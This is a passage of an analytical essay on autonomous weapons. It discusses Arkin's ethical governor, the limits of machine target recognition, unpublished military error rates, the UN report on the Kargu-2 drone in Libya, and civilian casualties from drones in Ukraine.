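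Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one standing order requires it. The governor resembles the monitor in runtime assurance, but it checks legal rules instead of a braking distance. A second component, the "responsibility advisor", requires the person who authorises force to accept responsibility explicitly before the mission. The design thus builds prior authorisation into the machine and records who gave it. In a simulation based on a real incident in Afghanistan, the governor blocked an attack on fighters gathered in a cemetery.

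But the governor has to identify the place as a cemetery and the people as fighters. A map can show the cemetery. Identifying fighters is the same recognition problem that limits every onboard constraint, and fighters have every reason to make it harder. Arkin acknowledges that the necessary perception doesn't exist yet, expects the first uses to be narrow ones alongside human soldiers, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet a high standard. That standard is to do better than people, which is much easier to meet than perfection, and critics who list a robot's possible mistakes without counting soldiers' mistakes haven't answered him.

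Arkin's case depends entirely on how often robots and people make mistakes. Better evidence about that wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because Sparrow could accept that a robot makes fewer mistakes and still object that nobody is responsible for those it does make.

### Error rates that nobody publishes

Armed forces seldom publish error rates. The figures from Ukraine count hits on intended targets, which helps commanders decide how many drones to send, but they leave out what the other drones hit and how many of the intended targets were lawful. A guidance system that raises the hit rate from 15% to 75% probably reduces the number of stray drones, but it would also make a drone five times as likely to hit a target chosen by mistake.

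In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that weapons including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The panel didn't establish that any of these drones had selected a person by itself, or that anyone had died as a result, though many people took the report as describing the first case of a robot killing someone without human control.

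Little is public about weapon reviews either. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the directive's senior review. When the group asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon has built nothing that needs a review, has categorised its weapons to avoid one, or has reviewed some in secret.

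Civilian casualty counts are better, but they don't show whether link outages increase harm to civilians. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine attributed 38 civilian deaths and 223 injuries in January 2025 to short-range drones, or 27% of civilian deaths and 30% of injuries that month. Most such drones at the time had a pilot watching live video, and the monitors remarked that the cameras should have helped pilots tell civilians from soldiers. A working link therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, but the count doesn't separate attacks made with a live picture from those in which the picture had been lost.

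An army could learn from its lost connections by recording each one, as Germany now requires for remotely driven cars. It could publish totals without giving away positions or tactics. Attack drones are harder to learn from than cars, because most destroy themselves and their records, and a jammed drone can't send its data back first.
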